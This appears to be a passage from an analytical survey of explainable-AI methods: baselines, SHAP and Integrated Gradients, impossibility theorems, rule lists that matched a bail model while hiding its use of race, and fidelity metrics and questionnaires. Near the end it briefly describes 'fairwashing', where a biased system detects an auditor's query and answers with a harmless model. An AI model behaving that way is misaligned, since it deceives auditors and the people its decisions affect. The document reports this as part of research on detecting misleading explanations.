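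The attributions depend heavily on the baseline, which is a contrast in Miller's sense and which someone has to choose. Sundararajan and his co-authors justify using one by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. A black image meets both conditions for many image classifiers, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent. Suppose the bank changed its baseline from the typical applicant to someone with the same loans and missed payments as the refused applicant but an income of 40,000. That person scores zero and gets the loan. The refused applicant's attributions are now −1 for income and zero for everything else. They still add up, but they attribute the whole refusal to her income,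 whereas the first set attributed most of it to her loans.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a different way to compute feature attributions that add up to the output. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

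SHAP starts from the base value, the output to expect when none of the features are known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. The order can matter, so SHAP averages the changes over every possible order. As a formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include feature i. M is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected output given only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in expected output when i is added. In any single order, the changes add up to the difference between the actual output and the base value, so their averages over all orders do too. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

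In one of their examples, a model produces a sickness score from two symptoms. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with only one, and 2 with both. A patient has both, and the baseline is a patient with neither.

| Order | Change from fever | Change from cough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever first | 0 to 5, so +5 | 5 to 2, so −3 |
| Cough first | 5 to 2, so −3 | 0 to 5, so +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

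The two symptoms get +1 each, which adds up to the score of 2. But if the patient's cough went away, the score would rise to 5. Anyone who took "+1 for cough" to mean that losing the cough would lower the score by 1 would be wrong about both the direction and the size of the change.

Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the score in this example between the two symptoms. The answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME, which is evidence that SHAP divides credit as people do, the question the study set out to test. The study doesn't show that people who see the two attributions can predict the score for a patient with one symptom, and nobody could work out that score of 5 from +1 and +1. A 2026 experiment with credit applicants found that lay readers misread SHAP charts.

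Lundberg and Lee also prove that, once the meaning of a missing feature is settled, only one additive attribution method has three properties: its attributions add up to the model's output, missing features get zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This result gives SHAP much of its authority. But other sets of reasonable requirements lead to other methods. Sundararajan et al. show that Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows a single path from baseline to input and always treats interchangeable features alike.

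Sundararajan and his co-authors also give a case where Integrated Gradients and SHAP disagree. The model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the first number is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. SHAP gives each number one half, because whichever is revealed second raises the output from 0 to 1. Both explanations satisfy the completeness axiom, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one.

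### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

When a model has only one feature, the axiom fixes that feature's attribution at the output minus the baseline output, whichever method produces it. One-feature models therefore show what the sum contains and leaves out. In each row below, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
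| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 + the distance from x to 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The first two models give the feature the same attribution, but a small increase in x raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. The second model's curve peaks at x = 0.75 and is falling at x = 1. Integrated Gradients measures this fall but averages it with the earlier rise, which gives 1.

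The first and third models behave identically near the input. Their attributions differ only because the third has a higher output at 0, far from that input. A reader who took the third model's attribution of 0 to mean that the feature has no effect would be wrong, since near the input the output rises one for one with x.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials whose researchers drew this last inference, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's result. A rule is either in force or not, so the problem can't come from averaging over a curve, but Shapley values can still mislead. If the sickness score with both symptoms were 0 instead of 2, fever and cough would each get an attribution of 0, even though losing either would still raise the score to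 5.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such cases are not rare, and that even a careful reader could not learn to spot them. They treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose the applicant wants to know how the bank's model responds to income near her own, say between 25,000 and 35,000. One hypothesis is that the score rises with income in that range, and the other is that it falls. She can use any rule to choose between them, including one that involves a coin toss, as long as the attributions are the only information about the model that the rule uses.

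Two numbers measure how good the rule is: specificity, the chance that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity, the chance that she rejects it when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate each number for the model that makes it lowest, because a reliable rule has to work whichever model the bank has. The two numbers sum to 100% for anyone who guesses without using the attributions. For example, tossing a coin gives 50% on both, while always answering "rises" gives 100% specificity and 0% sensitivity.

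The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues define the terms as follows:

- A method is complete if φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − the average of f over the baseline. The baseline can be one input or a whole set of them, such as the training data.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), each feature's attribution is the one its own function would get alone.

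SHAP, as usually implemented, and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. For any such method, specificity and sensitivity can't sum to more than 100%. A user who has only the attributions therefore isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range she is asking about. Second, the bank's model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

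The proof generalises the table of one-feature models. By completeness, a single feature's attribution equals the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model only outside the range can give that average any value, so any behaviour inside the range, rising or falling, can be paired with any attribution. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features, which can be sums of one-feature functions. Two models, one rising and one falling, can therefore have the same attribution, and any rule that uses only the attribution must treat them alike.

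Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. In recourse, which means advising a person on how to get a better result, the user needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature. In finding spurious features, the user needs to know whether the output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A user with only a complete and linear attribution may do no better than chance at either task.

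Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to the objection that trained models might behave better than the worst case. The first is a calculation for a family of simple one-feature models, axⁿ − x, where a is random. With the input at 1 and a suitable baseline centred on zero, the attribution and the model's slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time.

Their second reply is a set of experiments on eight datasets, five of them tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three of them collections of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained 10 neural networks and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions could have predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to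 guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, plain gradients, LIME and a method that averages gradients over nearby inputs sometimes did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

The recourse experiments are weaker evidence than they look. Their rule was to recommend raising a feature if its attribution was above some threshold, with no adjustment for the baseline. But an attribution also depends on which side of the baseline a person is on. The applicant's attribution for income is −1 because she earns less than the typical applicant, but more income would still help her. With an average case as the baseline, about half of all people are below it on any given feature, so this rule would do little better than chance even on a linear model. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with average values as the baseline than with minimum values,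 which nobody can be below.

Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because other researchers use attributions this way, so the experiments show that a common reading fails, but not that every reading fails on trained models. The theorem covers every reading, but only in the worst case. The experiments on spurious features used only the size of the attribution, so they avoid the problem of direction. The image results are harder to apply, because the features were single pixels and few people need to know what one pixel does.

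### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to find out what the model would do with a different input is to run it on that input. To check whether repaying one loan would have changed the refusal, the bank can enter two loans instead of three and look at the score. The answer in the counterfactual letter comes from this method, which doesn't depend on a baseline.

Harder questions need more runs. To find out whether a model responds to a feature anywhere in a range, Bilodeau and colleagues try random values in the range and look for a change in the output. This never raises a false alarm, because a model that ignores the feature never changes. It can miss a real response, but the chance of that shrinks with every run. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, a response of a given size must spread over a stretch of nearby values, which a random trial is likely to hit.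 For one feature, the formula is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest response that matters, δ is the width of the range and n is the number of runs. If ε is 1%, δ is 5% and L is 1, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

When several features may matter in combination, the number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For 10 features, such as 10 pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. That is practical for a fast model, but the method can't search every combination of pixels in a whole image. More efficient methods of trial and error exist, though it is unclear which questions they can reliably answer.

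The method also requires access to the model and a specific question, and each answer covers only that question. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this a strength. Their main advice is to define the task first and then choose a method that solves it, instead of producing attributions and hoping they will be useful.

Attributions are enough for some tasks. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact effect of changing the feature by one unit. The applicant's −4 for two extra loans becomes −2 per loan. She can work this out only if she knows that the model is linear and what the baseline is. The plain gradient, which doesn't satisfy the completeness axiom, reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even at this, because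 their attributions still depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

Developers can also use attributions as leads when looking for flaws in a model. Sundararajan and his co-authors applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target, and noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. When they investigated, they found that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about bonds. A false lead would have wasted some of their time, which is less serious than giving false advice to a loan applicant who may not get a second chance.

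### Why the sum is worth having

Many researchers defend the completeness axiom because it gives the attributions a meaning. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness grounds "the magnitude and sign of attributions". According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), it makes each attribution a portion of the change in the output. Without some such rule, a method could multiply all its attributions by ten and the user would have no basis for objecting. Sundararajan and his co-authors describe completeness more modestly, as a sanity check that the accounting is "somewhat comprehensive". They think it matters most where people use the output as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. A customer who pays 200 more than average can reasonably ask why, and an explanation that accounts for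 only 150 is incomplete.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, go further and consider efficiency the one essential axiom for this purpose, because it ties the attributions to the quantity the user wants to explain. The other axioms only govern how to divide that quantity, and many divisions add up to the same total. They suspect that SHAP appeals to people mainly because it breaks down a prediction, and less because of how it does so.

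This defence is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because a breakdown of the difference between two outputs need not show what a further change would do. An itemised bill, similarly, can be exact without showing what the next purchase would cost. The axiom widens an explanation's scope to one question, how this output's distance from the baseline divides among the features, and guarantees nothing about other questions. Sundararajan and his co-authors acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic of the network, both of which model-centred completeness would require.

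Some researchers would give up the axiom that attributions must add up to the output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, point out that users who only want to rank the features often don't need it. They trace several negative results about Shapley values, including Bilodeau and colleagues', to a second axiom, linearity, and propose methods that drop both. In their experiments, these methods show promise at identifying players, such as items of training data, that contribute positively.

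However, dropping the two axioms wouldn't fix the example of x and 3x − 2x². Li and colleagues still require that a feature that always adds the same amount, whatever the other features are, gets exactly that amount. Moving from 0 to 1 adds 1 in both models, so the attributions would again be equal. The problem is that describing a feature as either present or absent gives the output at only two values of the feature, and the applicant is asking about a third.

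### Correlated features

According to Il Idrissi and colleagues, the most important decision is how to define v(S), the output when only some features are known, and the axioms don't determine this. The original version of SHAP uses what the known features imply about the unknown ones. If income and postcode are correlated, for example, knowing the postcode changes the expected income. The usual software ignores these correlations and fills in the missing features from other people's records. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two definitions generally agree only if the features are independent.

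Each definition has a drawback. The original one can give credit to features that the model never uses. Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example in which the model adds two features and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. If the correlation is 0.8, dividing up the variation in the output gives the ignored feature 16% of the credit. The shares sum to 100%, so the explanation satisfies the axiom even though it wrongly suggests that the model uses the third feature. The usual software avoids this problem, but it may have to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a very high income with a very small tax bill. The model's outputs on such inputs may mean little.

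Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, which researchers should report alongside their results. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Correlated features cause trouble for rankings even when everyone uses the same method. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

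- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the developer retrains the model with a different random seed.
- It is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features and leaves no ties.

This use of "complete" has nothing to do with the completeness axiom. SHAP attributions add up for every model, however the ranking turns out.

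To prove this, suppose salary and bonus carry nearly the same information. Training can then produce one model that relies more on salary and another, just as accurate, that relies more on bonus. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say salary. A stable ranking must keep salary first for the second model as well. But a faithful ranking of the second model must put bonus first, which is a contradiction.

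Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to see how often this happens. On each dataset, they trained 20 models that differed only in their random seed and ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models had the two features in the opposite order from the majority. 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

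A dataset counts if even one pair is unstable, so datasets with more features have more chances to count. Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as conservative because testing 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the survey can also overcount, because a pair whose true rate of disagreement is only 5% would still cross the threshold about 8% of the time, and some datasets have hundreds of pairs. The survey supports the claim that unstable pairs are common, but it doesn't show that most SHAP rankings are mostly unreliable.

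A ranking of correlated features is unstable only if the features are also about equally important. In data on breast tumours, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, nearly the maximum of 50%. In loan data from the company Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important, and no pair swapped places.

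Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on the same task, using a simulation of 10,000 loan applications in which the applicants had five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus. For 43% of the refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on the model. This is awkward for lenders, who may be legally required to state their reasons.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features can't be told apart. In the simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable top reason. The average describes what models trained on such data tend to rely on, which suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general. But the applicant's refusal came from one model, and a ranking for that model can be both faithful and complete, even though it may change when the model is retrained. If that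 model relied mainly on her salary, a reported tie between salary and bonus would be stable, but it would describe all 25 models together rather than the one that produced her refusal.

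## Bail rules that matched the model and hid what it used

Someone deciding whether to deploy a model may want a description of the whole model instead of an explanation of each output. One common kind is a short list of if-then rules that approximates the model. An algorithm runs the model on many cases, records the outputs, and searches for a few readable rules that reproduce them. Developers usually judge the rules by how often they give the same output as the model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) ran an early experiment on whether that is enough. They wrote rule lists for a model that predicts which defendants are too risky to release on bail. One list agreed with the model on 98.2% of defendants but never mentioned that the model used race and gender, and it led most of the people who saw it to trust the model.

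### How a list can leave out race and still agree

Suppose a model labels everyone in racial group A as risky and everyone in group B as not risky. The town is segregated, and 100 defendants live as follows:

| | Lives in the north | Lives in the south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A (model's label: risky) | 48 | 2 |
| Group B (model's label: not risky) | 1 | 49 |

The rule "risky if the defendant lives in the north" gives the same label as the model for 48 + 49 = 97 defendants. Its output agreement is 97% even though the rule doesn't mention race, because output agreement doesn't measure which features the rule and the model use.

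Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that agreement can even be perfect. In their proof, two features always have the same value, the model uses one of them, and the explanation uses the other. They also prove a more general result, which needs only approximate correlation. Call a model or list "acceptable" if it includes the features users expect and leaves out those they object to. A misleading list exists whenever

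error of the best list + 2 × error of the best acceptable model + extra error of an acceptable list ≤ error that users tolerate

The first two errors are the shares of cases on which the list or the acceptable model differs from the original model. The third is the accuracy lost by requiring a list that describes the acceptable model to be acceptable too. If the three errors are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the left side is 3.5%, so a misleading list can satisfy anyone who accepts 96.5% agreement.

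### The bail experiment

The researchers used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The records had 37 features and showed whether each defendant had fled or committed a new crime. The participants were 47 law students. Of these, 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the other 31 reported at least some familiarity.

First, the students marked which features a model should use and which it should leave out. They most often chose to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. One of its rules labelled Black men who didn't pay rent as risky. Because the model was itself a rule list, the researchers could show it to some participants and find out what people thought of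 it when they knew how it worked.

They also wrote three lists to explain the model. Each of 41 participants saw the model or one of the lists, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The instructions included a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Output agreement | Would trust the model |
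| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| List with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| List with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| List with only the expected two | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had about ten people, so 9.1% and 10% each represent one person. The jump to 70% or 88% is still too large to attribute to chance. The difference between 70% and 88% is about two people, so the study gives little evidence that mentioning the expected features increased trust further. The reasons participants gave also suggest that race and gender were what mattered.

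The list with all four features was unsound because its reasons included jail terms and missed court dates, two features the model ignored. Yet it led people to the same verdict as the model itself. The lists that left out race and gender misled people, even though their agreement scores were within two percentage points of the score of the list that included them. A high score shows that the list and the model reach the same answers, but not that the list covers the model's reasons for them.

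A list this close to the model would treat defendants much as the model does. If a racial group makes up half of the defendants, 98.2% agreement means the list and the model can differ by at most 3.6 percentage points in the share of that group they label risky. So the list concealed the use of race but would have reproduced most of any racial disparity in the model's results. A student who objected to unequal results should have been almost as worried by the list as by the model. Few people could see that from the rules alone, and the study didn't show participants the results by race.

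The experiment shows that misleading lists with high agreement exist, but it does not measure how often ordinary methods produce them, because Lakkaraju and Bastani specified which features their algorithm should leave out. An algorithm that selects only for short rules and high agreement could still produce such a list by accident, since its criteria would not favor race over a feature that predicts the model's output equally well.

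### What would have exposed the omission

As with the refused loan, the simplest test is to change only the race in defendants' records and see whether the model's output changes. In the segregated town, this would reverse the model's label for all 100 defendants and the list's label for none, so their agreement would fall from 97% to 3%. The test amounts to Hase and Bansal's counterfactual simulation with the list in place of the user.

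Someone who can't alter the records can look at the cases where race and address don't match. The town has three, and the list gets all three wrong. The choice of test cases matters for local explanations too. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the test cases were relatively far from the case that a stand-in was supposed to explain. The stand-in agreed with the model better on those distant cases, which raised its average. The paper recommends also checking agreement at the case itself and in any region that matters for the explanation's intended use. Choosing other test cases doesn't help if two features always match, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, because only altered records can then distinguish them.

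A high average can also hide a loss of accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared neural networks with simple stand-ins that closely matched their predictions. The stand-ins did not reproduce the networks' accuracy gains over simpler models, and several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tried another remedy with the six students who had not taken part in the trust study. They could explore several explanations of the model, including one that showed how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result makes sense, because these students could look up what the short list had left out.

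All these checks depend on testing the model that is actually in use. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes an attack in which a biased system detects that a query comes from an auditor and uses a harmless model to answer it. The LIME and SHAP explanations then make the system look fair. The review calls this kind of deception "fairwashing".

Some researchers have proposed measures to detect false explanations. AXE, from *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), scores an explanation by how accurately the features it names predict the model's outputs. When *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack, AXE always scored the correct explanation higher than the false ones. But AXE would probably have missed the problem with the bail rules, because the features in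 those rules did predict the model's outputs. Features can do this just by being correlated with the ones the model uses.

### When users can see the model's mistakes

A few months before the bail study, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) reached the more reassuring conclusion, in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, that faithful explanations do not trick people into trusting a bad model. Their participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The researchers varied the classifier's accuracy (97%, 76% or 3%) and the explanation. Some participants saw the four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave valid responses, or about 32 for each of the nine combinations of accuracy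 and explanation.

To check the highlights, the researchers cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. With the influential words, it gave its original answer at least 97% of the time. With random words, it did so 72% to 77% of the time, where a coin toss would score 50%. Afterwards, participants filled in a trust questionnaire, with these average scores:

| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
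| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy mattered most. Fidelity made a clear difference only for the middling classifier, where random highlights reduced trust. Highlights never increased reported trust.

Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often participants dropped a correct label because the classifier disagreed. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases when participants saw influential words, 17% when they saw random words, and 6% when they saw none. The people who saw no words had reported the most trust, yet they were the least likely to adopt the classifier's mistakes. These figures are rough because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to be misled. Still, they suggest that a faithful explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

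The two studies are compatible. Participants in the tweet study had already labelled the tweets themselves, so they could easily spot a classifier that was nearly always wrong. The law students saw rules but no predictions, and they objected to the model's reasons rather than its accuracy. Random highlights also look odd, so the tweet study couldn't show whether people accept an explanation that looks sensible but is unfaithful. Papenmeier and colleagues left that question for later research, and the bail study suggests that people often accept such explanations.

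Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether more accurate explanations help people predict a model. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The curves had many similar bumps, so participants needed highlighting to find the stretch the AI used. The researchers shifted the highlighting to vary how much it overlapped that stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer correctly 69% of the time at 100% overlap, 63% at 85%, 54% at 70% and 53% at 55%, where guessing would score 50%. The drop in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was too uncertain to interpret, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55%. Many people stayed near chance even when the highlighting was perfect.

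With perfect highlighting, 23 of 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers. Only 12 of these 23 could describe the pattern the AI used, and nine named the wrong one. Some may have found the pattern hard to put into words. Others may have predicted the answers correctly for the wrong reasons, as the bail rules did. Prediction tests can therefore also overstate how well someone understands how a model reaches its answers.

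### Do fidelity measures recognise a perfect explanation?

Output agreement is one measure of fidelity. Many others, used for feature attributions, alter parts of the input and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four of them on decision trees. Anyone can follow a tree's path from the first question to the answer and see which pixels it checked, so the researchers used those pixels as the explanation and treated it as perfectly faithful. They trained one tree on 50,000 images of simple shapes on black backgrounds and another on shapes with textured backgrounds, then scored the explanations for 2,000 further images of each type.

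| Measure | Perfect score | Average, black background | Average, textured background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

No measure gave the explanations a perfect average score, and three of the four did much worse on textured backgrounds. The researchers attribute this to the altered images, which look less like the training data when a black patch covers part of a texture. They conclude that current measures aren't reliable enough for real use.

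That conclusion is a little too strong, because only part of each explanation was perfect. The explanations identified exactly which pixels the tree checked, but they also weighted each pixel using impurity, a measure that the training algorithm uses to choose what the tree checks. A pixel can have a high weight even if blacking it out has little effect on a particular output. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a mismatch between two meanings of importance. This doesn't explain why the same kind of explanation scored so much worse on textured backgrounds.

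A later benchmark has a similar problem. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) compared nine explanation methods against known answers and found none consistently faithful. On tabular data, the plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the true importances, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.64 and a version of SHAP 0.60. But the paper defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature falls by one small step, which is almost what a gradient measures, so a different definition could have put another method first.

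In the most recent work on the subject, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They prove that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures apply to explanations that pick out a few important words. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only those words are kept, and a smaller fall counts as better. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those words are deleted, and a larger fall counts as better.

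Suppose a classifier starts at a 40% probability that a tweet is offensive, adds 30 percentage points if the tweet contains any insult, and adds 20 if it contains a swear word. A tweet with two insults and a swear word gets 90%. One explanation names the first insult and another names the swear word.

| Explanation | Output with only that word | Output without that word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First insult | 70% | 90% |
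| Swear word | 60% | 70% |

The insult scores higher on sufficiency because it preserves more of the output by itself. The swear word scores higher on comprehensiveness, since deleting one insult changes nothing while the other remains. Papenmeier and colleagues tested their highlights for sufficiency, so they showed that the four words were enough to produce the classifier's answer, but not that the other words didn't matter.

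Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" leaves open which inputs to compare, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They think the explanation's purpose should guide these choices, though it may not settle all of them. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations of models that read documents, found that two of its faithfulness measures had no correlation with the others when ranking explanation methods. A developer could therefore make a method look better or worse by choosing the measure. For the bail model, at least the choice of inputs is clear. The students are concerned about race, so some of the comparisons have to change a defendant's race.

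## A questionnaire that asks whether an explanation seems complete

Researchers can compute fidelity measures without showing the explanation to anyone. To find out whether readers think an explanation covers enough, they usually hand out a questionnaire. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed one with a separate statement about completeness, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Users rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) after they have worked with a system and seen its explanations. In paraphrase, the statements are:

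1. I understand how the system works.
2. The explanation satisfies me.
3. It has enough detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It helps with my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

The fourth statement measures perceived completeness and the sixth measures subjective usefulness. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. In their view, whether something counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and wants to do. So the refused applicant could rate the bank's letter 5 for completeness and an auditor could rate it 1 without either being mistaken.

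Hoffman and colleagues also wrote an Explanation Goodness Checklist for researchers or subject experts who did not build the system and who judge its explanations independently of any user. Its seven yes-or-no items cover nearly the same qualities, including whether the explanation is sufficiently complete. The main omission is usefulness for the user's goals, which an outside judge may not know, so an explanation can pass the checklist and still leave users dissatisfied.

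The checklist doesn't depend on users, but it doesn't measure model-centred completeness either, because no item requires the judges to compare the explanation with the model. An expert who applied the checklist to the bail rules could have ticked "complete" without learning that the model used race.

### How well the scale was tested

The first draft had nine statements. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explanation researchers, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, to mark each statement as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The agreement score runs from −1 to 1, and the usual threshold is 0.50. Averages for professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60. A score of 0.43 means that about 72% of the answers were favourable, but the test was lenient because it counted both "useful" and "essential" as favourable.

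The researchers dropped a statement that many raters found confusing, which said that the explanation contained irrelevant details. It was the only statement on which extra material counted against an explanation, so the scale does not directly measure whether an explanation is too long.

People who agreed more with one statement tended to agree more with the others. Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of this consistency, was 0.86 out of 1. This supports combining the answers into a single satisfaction score, but it also suggests that the completeness statement may add little information of its own. Similarly, Liedeker and colleagues found that one factor accounted for most of the variation in people's ratings of counterfactual explanations.

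*MetaExplainer* (2025), which describes a system that produces several types of explanation, reports similar results. Users rated five types on statements much like Hoffman and colleagues'. Average ratings for completeness ranged from 3.14 to 3.88 and put the five types in the same order as the ratings for detail and for understanding. Users rated every type lower for completeness than for detail, so they didn't treat the two statements as identical. But a developer choosing between the five types would have got the same ranking without asking about completeness.

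Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether scores on the scale differ between good and bad explanations. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight volunteers gave the good explanations an average total of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but with so few people it was only marginally significant (p < 0.08). The published scale has eight statements and a maximum total of 40, so the volunteers presumably used a longer version.

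The researchers conclude that the scale is valid, but this test can't establish that. The bad explanations differed from the good ones in detail, relevance and truth, so nobody can tell which difference the volunteers noticed. One bad explanation claimed that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the most common path of earlier hurricanes from the same place. This is false, but it is tidy and easy to believe, so a reader who knows nothing about forecasting would have little reason to call it incomplete.

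### Completeness in a catalogue of twelve properties

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews how researchers evaluate explanations and sorts the qualities they look for into twelve properties. Two of these are correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"), which correspond to soundness and model-centred completeness. The paper describes ways to score both without users.

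They divide completeness into two parts. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working an explanation describes. Researchers often assess it only by argument, for instance that a printout of the model contains everything. Output-completeness is how well an explanation accounts for the model's output, and a computer can test it. The sufficiency test that Papenmeier and colleagues ran does this by giving the model only the highlighted parts of the input. Another test is output agreement, on which the misleading bail rules scored highly.

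An explanation can score high on output-completeness without being useful to the reader. Nauta and colleagues give the example of an explanation that highlights an entire image. It passes the sufficiency test because the model receives the same image and gives the same answer, but it doesn't show the user which parts mattered.

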